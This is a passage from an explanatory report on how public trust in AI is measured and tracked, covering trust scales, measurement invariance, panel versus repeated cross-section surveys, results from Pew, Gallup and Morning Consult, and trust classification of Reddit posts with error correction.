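Small changes in wording can also affect the results of a survey that seems to repeat the same question. When Pew first asked about concern and excitement in 2021, it gave a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". It now refers simply to AI, but reports the results as one trend. The ratio of concerned to excited people has grown from about 2:1 to more than 5:1. The new wording may explain some of that increase, but probably not all of it.

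### Scales with several items

Answers to a single question also contain a lot of noise, because people misread it, click on the wrong box or happen to be in a bad mood. Psychologists therefore often ask several questions, called items, and average the answers. They model each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when a person's trust rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer the model predicts for someone with zero trust, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. If the errors are independent and similar in size, averaging 12 items reduces the typical error to about 29% (1/√12) of that for a single item.

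The most widely used scale for trust in AI has 12 items. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for automated systems in general, and researchers call it the Trust in Automation Scale or the Trust between People and Automation scale. Seven of the items are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". People answer each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Many researchers reverse the negative items, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 answers into one score.

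Reliability is how consistent the results are when someone repeats a measurement under the same conditions, as Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, define it. Researchers can ask the same people twice, or they can check whether people who give high answers to one item also give high answers to the others. The usual statistic for the second method is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r, it is roughly

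α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Construct validity is how well a scale measures the intended concept. Researchers judge it by whether scores are related to other variables as theory predicts. Twelve questions about whether Ruth likes computers could form a very reliable scale without measuring her trust in the benefits model.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath et al., 2025) tested the 12-item scale on two groups of 270 Americans. Each person in the first group read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helps people choose a phone plan, or an app that diagnoses illness. Half of them read that it performed well and half that it performed badly. Trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well, a very large difference. The second group read about systems that acted with more or less integrity, and trust differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard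 deviations.

The scale also predicted whether people intended to use the system. Together with age, education, the description they had read and their general tendency to trust, it explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the system was imaginary and people responded to "I can trust the AI assistant" shortly before "I would follow the system's recommendation", which is close in meaning. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions.

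Twelve items are too many for measuring trust every few minutes or for adding just a question or two to a national survey. McGrath and colleagues therefore picked three, on how confident people are in an AI assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two more experiments with about 180 people each, scores on this short form also fell when people read about a poor or unfair assistant, and they predicted intentions about as well as the full scale.

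The short form had an alpha of 0.97, slightly higher than the full scale's 0.95. By the formula above, its three items have an average correlation of about 0.92, compared with about 0.61 for the full scale. Such a high correlation suggests that the three items are almost the same question. The short form has no item on integrity because those items did less well in the statistical tests. A low score can therefore show that people trust a system less, but not whether they think it is inaccurate or unfair. For a benefits model, the department would need to know which.

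Researchers often alter these scales, for example by replacing "the system" with "the AI". Larasati and colleagues report that most studies that adapt a scale never test the new version. For their own 16-item scale on trust in medical AI, they interviewed members of the public about how they understood each item. Such interviews would be a simple way to find out what people have in mind when a question mentions "AI".

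### Trust and distrust as separate factors

Reversing the negative items and averaging everything assumes that distrust is simply the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues thought so because people's ratings of trust and distrust had correlations of about −0.95. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the assumption on 1,485 Americans. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, one system working well and the other badly, and filled in the 12-item scale after each. The bad chatbot claimed that the sky is brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

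They then used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a proposed structure reproduces the pattern of people's answers. A factor is an underlying quantity, such as trust, that makes the answers to several items rise and fall together. A model with a single factor fitted badly, scoring 0.157 on a common measure of misfit for which they wanted a value below 0.06. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better. It scored 0.103, still above the target, but met the targets on two other measures.

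The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, so they were closely related but not exact opposites. Some of that correlation came from the experiment's design, because good systems both raised trust and lowered distrust. The study's averages and spreads imply a correlation nearer to −0.5 among people who had watched systems of the same quality.

If trust and distrust are separate, a single scale from distrust to trust can hide important differences. Suppose an official who has used the benefits model for a year trusts it to spot mistyped rent figures but distrusts its treatment of disabled claimants. The official scores 6 out of 7 for both trust and distrust. A new colleague who knows almost nothing about the model scores 2 for both. Reversing the distrust scores turns the official's 6 into a 2 and the colleague's 2 into a 6. Averaging each person's trust and reversed distrust scores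 then gives both people a 4, even though the colleague needs information and the official may have found a fault that the department should fix.

Cases like the official's may be uncommon. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,426 Chinese and American users of generative AI into six groups according to their answers. Only 3.7% combined high trust with a strong sense of risk, while 53.7% had high trust and saw little risk. For most of these users, a single score would have described their views roughly correctly. But the participants came from online panels and had all used generative AI, so the study excluded people like the new colleague.

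The second factor may also come from the wording of the questions. Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, explain that a careless respondent who ticks 5 for every item will agree both that a system is reliable and that it is deceptive. People with no strong view may do much the same. Scharowski and Perrig cite research in which careless answers from 10% of respondents were enough to distort a scale's apparent structure. A national survey in China described in *Beyond Risk Reduction* had a similar problem with a six-item scale of people's general tendency to trust automated technology. Answers to one positive item about competence were barely related to answers to one reversed item about wariness.

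In reply, Scharowski and colleagues cite correlations with emotions. Positive feelings correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17), while negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust (0.46) than with trust (−0.32). If trust and distrust were exact opposites, the two correlations in each pair would be the same size. But some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would produce the same pattern, so these correlations can't show whether trust and distrust are opposites. A better test would be whether distrust predicts people's behaviour after controlling for trust.

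McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but still average all 12 items, which Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against. Publishing a separate score for each factor seems sensible whoever is right, because readers can combine the two scores into one but can't reverse the calculation.

### Comparing countries and groups

Averaging several items reduces random error, but not differences between countries in how people use the scale. The usual word for "trust" may suggest a close friendship in one language and only an absence of worry in another. People in some countries may also be more reluctant to criticise anything to a stranger. Such differences change the intercept in the measurement model.

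Suppose two countries both have an average trust of 5 and a loading of 0.8, but the intercept is 1.0 in country A and 0.4 in country B. Their average answers will be

A: 1.0 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.0

B: 0.4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4

A would rank well above B in a league table, although people in the two countries trust AI equally. Average trust in B would have to rise to 5.75 for its score to match A's. If the loadings also differed, the same rise in trust would increase the score more in one country than in the other.

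Measurement invariance means that a scale works the same way in each group, and researchers test it in stages. They first check that the same items belong together in every group (configural invariance), then that the loadings are equal (metric invariance), and finally that the intercepts are equal (scalar invariance). Equal loadings are enough to compare how strongly trust relates to something else, such as age. Comparing average trust also requires equal intercepts, or at least enough items with equal intercepts.

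When people in different countries answer the rest of a scale similarly but answer one item differently, researchers can tell that the item is unusual. They cannot make this comparison with a single question. Even with a long scale, they cannot detect a habit that raises the answers to every item equally, because it looks exactly like higher trust.

Sun and colleagues tested a 22-item scale of their own on 700 people in China and 726 in the United States. The items grouped together in the same way in both countries and had equal loadings, but the model fitted only after the researchers let some of the intercepts differ. They conclude that the scale "demonstrated measurement invariance across cultural and gender groups". That is accurate for gender, where every test succeeded, but too strong for the two countries.

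There is little other evidence on AI scales. *GAAIS-J*, which presents a Japanese version of a scale of general attitudes to AI, lists testing the scale across genders and age groups, and ideally across languages, as future work. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, which compares China and the United States, shows that the problem can arise before intercepts are compared. One of its scales measured trust in unfamiliar relatives and ordinary friends, and it was much less reliable among Americans, perhaps because they don't see these people as one category. Some respondents might not see "AI" as one category either.

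A much larger study of trust in scientists suggests how much a lack of invariance matters in practice. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions and found that the loadings were equal but the intercepts were not. They tried alignment, which estimates each country's average while allowing some items to work differently there. It succeeded for only two of the scale's four parts, so they dropped the other two.

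Afterwards, 62 of the 68 places had a different rank, with a typical move of three positions and a maximum of 15. The overall order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the old and new lists. Most of the movement came from dropping half the items rather than correcting the intercepts. When Yang and Ma compared rankings from the same six items with and without alignment, the correlation was 0.995 and the typical move was one position. They also report that survey researchers still disagree about whether comparisons between countries need strict invariance.

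If AI surveys behave similarly, large gaps between countries are probably real, but small ones could easily be artefacts. Morning Consult's single question about ChatGPT gives a net trust of +80 in Nigeria, +18 in the United States and +11 in the United Kingdom. Different answering habits could easily explain the seven-point gap between the United States and the United Kingdom, but they would have to differ enormously to explain the gap between Nigeria and the United States.

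The same problem can arise between groups within a country. A benefits official may take "the system is reliable" to mean that it rarely crashes, while a claimant may take it to mean that it rarely stops payments wrongly. Some items don't fit claimants at all. An item in the medical scale by Larasati and colleagues begins "I know what will happen the next time I use the system", but Ruth has never used the benefits model and never will. To compare her trust with an official's, researchers would need items that make sense to both, and would then have to test whether the intercepts and loadings are the same for officials and claimants.

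## How trust is tracked over time and what the surveys show

People can also use a scale differently from one year to the next. If a scandal makes it more acceptable to criticise software, people who trust it as much as before may still give it lower scores. Measuring a trend therefore involves all the difficulties of measuring trust once, plus new ones, starting with whether to survey the same people again.

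### Fresh samples and returning respondents

Most surveys that track trust in AI are repeated cross-sections, in which researchers ask a new sample the same questions each time, rather than returning to the same people as in a panel study. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used repeated cross-sections to find that concern about AI in welfare had grown.

Suppose that 31% of adults trust a system in one year and 27% in the next. Perhaps 4% stopped trusting it and nobody else changed their mind, or perhaps 15% stopped trusting it and 11% started. Two cross-sectional surveys would give the same result in both cases, but a panel survey, which questions the same people each time, could distinguish them. The difference would matter if most of the 15% were claimants whose benefits the system had got wrong.

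Panels also measure change more precisely, because lasting differences between people cancel out when each person is compared with their earlier self. If answers have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of r between waves, the standard error of the average change in a panel of n people is

σ√(2(1 − r)/n)

For two separate samples of n people, it is σ√(2/n).

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) published both kinds of comparison for a survey about AI. It interviewed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Comparing the two full samples as if they were separate gives a rise of 11.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6), while comparing each person's two answers gives 12.5 points (9.0 to 16.1).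 Fresh samples would have needed almost twice as many people to produce an interval as narrow as the second. The survey had no question about trust, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence of how trust has changed.

The share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States fell only slightly between spring and summer, from 42% to 39%. But the correlation between people's two answers was only 0.64, so many must have answered differently the second time. Presumably some had changed their minds, while others had read the question differently or clicked on the neighbouring answer. It takes at least three survey waves to distinguish real changes of mind from these other causes, because only real changes accumulate over time.

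People drop out of panels, a problem that cross-sections avoid. The Annenberg survey kept 93% of its spring respondents. At that rate, fewer than half would remain after ten more waves. If 31% of the original panel trusted a system, but only 20% of those who later dropped out did, then 43% of the remaining members would trust it after the ten waves, even if nobody had changed their mind. Researchers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to people who stayed and whose earlier answers were similar to those of the dropouts. The correction fails if people leave because they recently lost trust, as a claimant might after their payments stop.

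Repeated questioning can also change the people who stay. Ruth might first learn of the benefits model from the questionnaire and then read about it before the next wave. A panel of people like her would gradually become better informed than the public it is supposed to represent. Researchers can check for this by asking newcomers the same questions at the same time. Annenberg's summer sample included 79 people who had not taken part in spring, but a percentage from a group that small has a margin of error of about 14 points.

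Pew and Gallup draw each sample from a standing panel but publish totals without tracking how each person's answers change. Some people may answer the same question in several years, so dropout and repeated questioning could affect these series too.

### Is the change larger than chance?

For two separate samples, the standard error of the difference between two percentages is

SE = √(d₁p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + d₂p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

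where p is the share who trust something, n is the sample size, and d is the design effect. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance, and it equals 1 for a simple random sample. If nothing had changed, a difference of more than about two standard errors would occur by chance in roughly one comparison in 20.

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of American adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. If Gallup had surveyed 1,000 people each year with a design effect of 1.7, the standard error of the change would have been 2.6 points. The 4-point fall would then have been about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 3,270 people each year and the same design effect, the standard error would have been 1.5 points and the fall about 2.7 standard errors.

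The actual samples were 3,270 people in 2026 (Bentley-Gallup, 2026) and 3,007 in 2025. But the design effect was larger than 1.7. Bentley-Gallup (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.8 points, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.8, which implies a design effect of about 2.5. If it was the same in 2026, the standard error of the change is 1.8 points and the fall is about 2.2 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 7.5 points.

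Rounding adds more uncertainty, because a reported fall from 31% to 27% could be a drop of about three points (30.5% to 27.4%) or nearly five (31.4% to 26.5%). Trust probably fell, but Gallup's phrase "edged downward" fits the evidence better than "collapsed".

### Changes in wording, meaning and composition

A change in survey results that is too large to be chance can still have a cause other than a change in trust. The simplest is new wording, such as Pew's removal of the definition that opened its 2021 question about concern and excitement. The results in Pew Research Center (2026) suggest that the new wording explains little of the rise in concern. The share of people who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021, with the old wording, and 38% in December 2022, with the new wording. It then rose to 52% by the summer of 2023, with no further change in wording.

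A separate survey supports the idea that the jump was real. The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that 39% agreed in 2022 and 52% in 2023, though the set of countries has varied. When pollsters have to change a question, they can avoid doubts about whether a change in the results is real by asking a random half of one sample the old version and the other half the new one.

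Even when surveys repeat the same wording, people may be answering a different question, because the meaning of "AI" has changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 Americans which type of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned driverless cars. There is no matching figure for 2021, but few people can have been thinking of chatbots like today's.

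Suppose average trust is 45 out of 100 for chatbots and 25 for police cameras. If 10% of people think of chatbots when they read "AI" and the rest think of cameras, average trust in "AI" will be 27. If half of them later think of chatbots, it will rise to 35, although nobody's trust in either technology has changed. Researchers could estimate this effect by asking respondents in every wave what "AI" brings to mind. Giving respondents a definition also helps, but a broad definition still lets them choose their own example.

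The third problem is composition. Morning Consult found that the share of Americans who said they used AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Suppose that average trust is 60 among users and 20 among non-users. The overall average would then be

May 2024: 0.31 × 60 + 0.69 × 20 = 32.4

April 2026: 0.49 × 60 + 0.51 × 20 = 39.6

Average trust has risen by 7.2 points because the mix of groups has changed, while trust within each group is flat. If the mix had changed in the same way but the overall average had stayed at 32.4, trust within the groups would have fallen by an average of 7.2 points.

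Real differences between users and non-users are at least as large. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC asked 1,090 American adults in November 2025, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Half said they had a lot of trust or some. The figure was 80% among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 73% among weekly users, 56% among occasional users and 20% among people who never used it. Between April and November, the share who never used AI had fallen from 51% to 38%. NORC didn't ask about trust in April, so the change in trust over that period is unknown. But if each group had trusted AI as much in April as it did in November, growth in use alone would have raised overall trust by seven points, from 43% to 50%.

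Splitting the results by use can mislead too. In the example with 31% users, the 18% of adults who took up chatbots might have had a trust of 40 all along, which is high for non-users but low for users. Their switch would then lower average trust from 60 to 52.7 among users and from 20 to 12.9 among non-users. A pollster could truthfully report that trust had fallen in both groups, although no individual's trust had changed and the overall average was still 32.4. Only a panel would reveal what had happened. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, but a single wave cannot show whether using AI made people trust it or trusting people were quicker to try it.

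The mix of users may vary with the season. In the Annenberg survey, the share who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% in spring to 16% in summer, perhaps partly because of holidays from work and college. If so, a trust survey that moved from March to July could record a fall in trust only because the mix of users had changed.

### Trust in businesses that use AI

Bentley University and Gallup run a survey that avoids some of these problems. At about the same time each year, they ask a sample from a randomly recruited panel, "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?"

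| Survey | Dates | Sample | Margin of error | Trust "a lot" or "some" | Under-30s who trust "a lot" or "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley-Gallup 2023 | 8–15 May | 5,458 | ±1.8 | 21% | – |
| Bentley-Gallup 2024 | 29 April–6 May | 5,835 | ±2.1 | 23% | – |
| Bentley-Gallup 2025 | 5–12 May | 3,007 | ±2.8 | 31% | 30% |
| Bentley-Gallup 2026 | 4–11 May | 3,270 | – | 27% | 20% |

The rise from 2024 to 2025 was about five standard errors, twice as large as the fall that followed, so trust in 2026 was still well above its 2023 level. Someone could therefore show Americans gaining trust by starting the chart in 2023, or losing it by starting in 2025.

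The ten-point fall among adults under 30 comes from a far smaller sample than the four-point fall among all adults. If about 500 people under 30 responded in each wave and the design effect was again 2.5, their fall was 2.3 standard errors, so the evidence for it is hardly stronger than for the overall fall. Gallup also singled out this group because its change was the largest. If trust had not changed in any of four age groups, there would still be about an 8% chance of measuring a change this large in at least one of them.

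Other results make a real fall among young adults more likely. In the same survey, the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%, and the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Pew, using a different sample, also found growing concern in this age group over almost the same period.

Pew asks a similar question about confidence in American companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". The share with at least some confidence was 32% in August 2024 and 33% in February 2026, a change with a margin of error of about two points. This flat result doesn't contradict Gallup's rise and fall, because Pew didn't ask the question in 2025 and would have missed a peak that year.

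Confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively did decline: the share with at least some confidence fell from 29% to 25%, and the share with none rose from 21% to 26%. If Knowles and Richards are right that public trust depends on whether people believe someone is policing AI, this question may be a better early warning of falling trust than questions about the technology.

### Concern about AI in daily life

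Pew's longest series measures people's feelings about AI rather than their trust in it. Respondents say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest wave, from 22 to 28 June 2026, had 3,488 respondents. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) is the source for the age groups.

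| | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Overall concern has been almost constant since 2023 because opposite changes in two age groups roughly cancelled out. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. An organisation that followed only the national figure would have missed both changes.

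The people in each age group also change over time. Most Americans who were under 23 in June 2026 were too young for the survey in November 2021. Part of the rise among young adults could therefore come from teenagers who were already more worried turning 18, rather than from anyone becoming more worried.

Both low readings for all adults were taken in November or December, and all four high ones between June and August. A seasonal effect of 14 points is hard to believe, especially since Ipsos found a similar jump, but a winter wave would settle whether there is one. After June 2024, Pew added some telephone interviews to its surveys, which had been entirely online. The overall result changed by only one point between the 2023 and 2024 waves, so the new method probably made little difference.

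### Brands and countries

Morning Consult tracks trust in individual brands daily, so it can date changes that an annual survey would miss. The average net trust of ten AI brands in the United States rose from about 6 in January 2025 to 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that the decline began amid news about layoffs, deepfakes, and harm to users' mental health and privacy. Many other things happened that autumn, so the timing alone does not show that this news caused the decline.

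Most of the ten brands scored lower in April 2026 than in April 2025. xAI fell the most, by 5.5 points, while Gemini gained six. The average change was a fall of 1.4 points, counting each brand equally. Pew's February survey shows how many people use products from seven of them. Weighting those seven by number of users reduces their average fall from 1.2 points to 0.7.

The results were worse when the question was about AI in general. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the share of Americans who told Morning Consult that they trusted AI a lot or some fell from 44% to 37%, and the share who did not trust it at all rose from 27% to 36%. People may have come to trust AI as a whole less while keeping the same opinion of the one or two products they use.

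Trust in those products is rising in much of the world. Over the year to April 2026, net trust in Gemini rose in all 15 countries for which the report gives changes, by between 0.5 points (Canada) and 31 points (Vietnam). Net trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of them, including Indonesia (11 points), India (10) and Brazil (8), and fell in Australia (6.5), Canada (3.1) and the United States (1.4). Both products gained 4.6 points in the United Kingdom, although Laughlin describes the distrust as a problem of the English-speaking countries.

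The smaller changes may be due to chance. If a share t of people trust a product and a share u distrust it, the variance of net trust in a simple random sample of n people is (t + u − (t − u)²)/n. Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand in each country. With 40% trusting ChatGPT and 22% distrusting it, the standard error of a change between two months would be 1.5 points for the largest samples and 4.1 for the smallest. The American fall is within one standard error even with the largest sample.

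The biggest increases may also partly reflect growing familiarity. Suppose 40% of a country's people have an opinion of Gemini and four in five of those trust it, which gives a net trust of 24. If the share with an opinion grows to 70% and four in five still trust it, net trust rises to 42. In Japan, where net trust in ChatGPT and Gemini has been rising, the share of people using each product grew by about 15.5 points in the same year.

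*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest international study of trust in AI, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study with funding from the consulting and accounting firm KPMG. Each respondent read a definition of AI and was then randomly assigned questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI in general. For 17 countries, the researchers compared some of the answers with a survey from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. On average, people in those countries had become less trusting and more worried. The two samples were independent, so the comparison cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

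The study supports a trend only for those 17 countries. In the latest wave, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Gillespie and colleagues classed 54% of people overall as wary, which leaves 46% trusting. Only four of the 17 countries (Brazil, China, India and South Africa) are emerging economies. If each country matched the average for its group, trust across the 17 would be about 43%. Comparing 17 countries in 2022 with 47 in 2024–25 would therefore hide about three points of any fall. The samples also differ in how well they represent their countries. Stanford HAI points out that the Nigerian respondents, for example, were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general.

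Ipsos's international survey shows that optimism about AI is a poor measure of trust in it. The share of people who thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025. But between 2023 and 2025, the share who trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data fell from 50% to 48%, and the share who trusted AI not to discriminate went from 56% to 55%.

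### Where the series agree and conflict

The American surveys mostly show that trust was low throughout and that attitudes worsened between 2025 and 2026. Gallup and Morning Consult found an improvement before the decline. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that views of AI had become more negative while its use had increased. The most recent trust figures are from late July 2026, when Ipsos (2026) repeated some questions about specific tasks. It found little change in a year: 25% trusted AI to plan holiday itineraries, up from 23%, and 18% trusted it to come up with new products and services, down from 21%.

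Some survey results appear to conflict because the surveys ask different questions. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In Pew's, the share who are more concerned than excited about AI stayed within two points throughout. Both use randomly recruited panels of American adults, so differences in who was surveyed are unlikely to explain the discrepancy. People can presumably notice more benefits from AI without becoming less concerned about it.

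Young adults' trust also seems to depend on what the survey asks about. In NORC's November survey, 55% of people under 30 trusted the information that AI provides, compared with 42% of those aged 30 to 44. In Gallup's survey six months later, under-30s had the least trust of any age group in businesses that use AI. A student may find a chatbot's answers useful and still expect employers to use the same technology to avoid hiring graduates.

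Other conflicts come from surveying different populations. Morning Consult asks about ChatGPT in the same way in every country, yet trust rose in India and fell in Australia. A pooled global trend would describe neither country. The Melbourne study found falling trust, while Morning Consult found mostly rising trust. The two surveys differ in several ways, including the countries, the years and whether the question names a product, so nobody can attribute the gap to any single difference.

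Two surveys from late 2025 conflict in a way that is harder to explain. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* found that the share of Americans with a positive view of AI's effect on society had risen over four waves and reached a majority by December 2025. A month earlier, only 37% of NORC's respondents expected AI to make society better, and 54% expected it to make society worse. NORC asked about the next 20 years, and people may think AI is helpful now but will do harm later. The samples may also differ. Even in the South Carolina survey, only 34% had high or very high confidence in AI tools, so a positive view of AI again did not imply trust.

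Almost none of these series measure trust in one specific system. Gallup's question covers every business and every use of AI, Pew's covers AI in daily life, and the Melbourne study's most specific questions cover whole fields such as healthcare. Apart from local polls, such as those on robotaxis in San Francisco, the figures that come closest to tracking one system are Morning Consult's for ChatGPT and Gemini. But Morning Consult's question doesn't say what people are trusting the product to do, and OpenAI and Google keep replacing the models behind the names. None of the national or international series tracks trust in a single system that makes or informs decisions about people, such as the one that picked out Ruth's claim.

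## Evidence from online posts and from behaviour

Online posts are dated and many mention a specific product, so they can show how people reacted in the week after a company replaced the model behind that product, which an annual survey cannot do. Behaviour, such as using a system or appealing against its decisions, also leaves dated records. With both kinds of evidence, people don't have to come up with a trust score, but researchers have to infer trust from what people wrote or did.

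### Tone and trust

Most research on posts uses sentiment analysis, in which software classifies each post's tone as positive, negative or neutral. Tone is different from stance, which *Stance Detection* (2023) defines as how a person would answer a proposition. For example, a post celebrating a politician's departure from office is positive in tone, but its writer opposes the politician.

The tone of a post may not show how much its writer trusts an AI system. Take an invented post: "I love this chatbot! It made up three court cases today and I laughed until I cried." The tone is positive, but the writer probably knows not to trust the chatbot with legal research. Negative posts can likewise come from people who trusted a system a great deal. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) cites the case of some users who felt they had lost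 a friend when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT.

A post's tone often doesn't match its stance on the topic. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) examines a set of hand-labelled tweets in which 60% of those about atheism had a positive tone, but 63% opposed atheism. Only about 35% of the tweets that favoured their topic had a positive tone.

### Trust and distrust on Reddit

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) applies the usual steps of sentiment analysis to Reddit but measures trust and distrust instead of tone. Reddit is a website made up of discussion forums called subreddits.

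The researchers downloaded 1.9 million posts from 39 subreddits, published between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2025. They kept the 230,576 that contained a keyword such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM" and had at least five words of text. Almost half of these came from r/ChatGPT. Only 13 of the 128,322 posts from r/technology, a general-interest subreddit, met the criteria, probably because most posts there are links with no text.

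Next, researchers define the labels, in this case trust, distrust, both and neither. The paper's definition of trust resembles that of Mayer and colleagues. But the instructions for annotators describe trust as a "belief in the reliability, competence, or integrity" of generative AI or the companies behind it, which leaves out vulnerability and doesn't separate trust in the product from trust in its maker. One post labelled as trust came from someone who loves having ChatGPT explain technical matters as if advising a medieval noble. The post shows that the writer enjoyed using the chatbot, but not that they had anything at stake.

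People then label a sample by hand. Five paid annotators read each of 2,690 posts, and the researchers kept the 2,227 on which at least three agreed. All five agreed on only a quarter of those. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. People often disagree about whether a post expresses trust, so no software can match all of them.

The fourth step is to build a classifier. Researchers can train a small language model on the hand-labelled posts, or prompt a large one with the definitions. Pessianzadeh and colleagues tried both, and got their best results by prompting GPT-5.1 without any examples. They tested it on 446 hand-labelled posts they had set aside. Precision is the share of posts given a label that actually fit it, and recall is the share of posts fitting a label that are given it.

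| Label | Precision | Recall | Share of all 230,576 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.88 | 0.80 | 31% |
| Distrust | 0.86 | 0.91 | 26% |
| Neither | 0.55 | 0.65 | 41% |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1% |

Finally, the researchers calculate each label's share of the posts for every week or month. In most months, 30–35% of posts expressed trust and 20–30% distrust. Trust rose in mid-2023, after the releases of GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and distrust spiked around OpenAI's developer conference in November 2023. But OpenAI's board also dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, that month, and monthly figures cannot separate the effects of the two events.

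Software also classified the posts by the reason given for trust or distrust and by the type of writer. Personal experience was by far the most common reason for both. About 95% of the posts expressing trust concerned competence and 11% concerned integrity, though the classifier was poor at recognising integrity. Business leaders, academics and software developers expressed more trust than distrust, while AI ethicists and the general public expressed more distrust. The largest group, users of generative AI, was evenly divided.

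Rahimzadeh and colleagues designed a better test of the effect of releases, comparing posts about a company's models just before and just after each one. After Anthropic's releases, the share of positive posts rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points and the share of negative posts fell by 4.4. The changes for OpenAI were in the same direction but less than one point. When DeepSeek released R1, the share of negative posts rose by 16 points. A release may also change who posts, so even these comparisons don't show that individuals changed their minds.

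Of the posts they classified, 38% were negative and 20% positive, although Pessianzadeh and colleagues had found slightly more trust than distrust on the same website. The two studies used different subreddits, dates and filters. It probably also matters that one labelled sentiment and the other trust, since people complain about tools that they trust and use every day. A review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), describes sentiment towards tools like ChatGPT on social media as generally neutral to positive. Researchers could probably get either a positive or a negative result from online posts by choosing among defensible methods.

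### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

A classifier's mistakes do not simply cancel out. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 posts express distrust. The classifier catches 90% of them, but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. It flags 90 + 90 = 180 posts, so the researcher reports 18% instead of 10%. If s is the classifier's recall and f its false alarm rate, a true share θ appears as

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

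Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is the true share. Mistakes also distort trends. If distrust doubled from 10% to 20%, the uncorrected figure would rise only from 18% to 26%. If a new kind of joke raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 15%, the uncorrected figure would rise from 18% to 22.5% even if people's views had not changed. Researchers who track posts for years therefore need to keep labelling new samples by hand.

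They also need enough hand labels to estimate s and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a classifier with 90% recall and a 30% false alarm rate. In that case, it takes about 200 hand-labelled items to get a confidence interval narrower than ten points, however many items the software labels. The correction can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of British police logs, a similar method cut the share of incidents with uncertain evidence of vulnerability from 17.3% to 5.7%.

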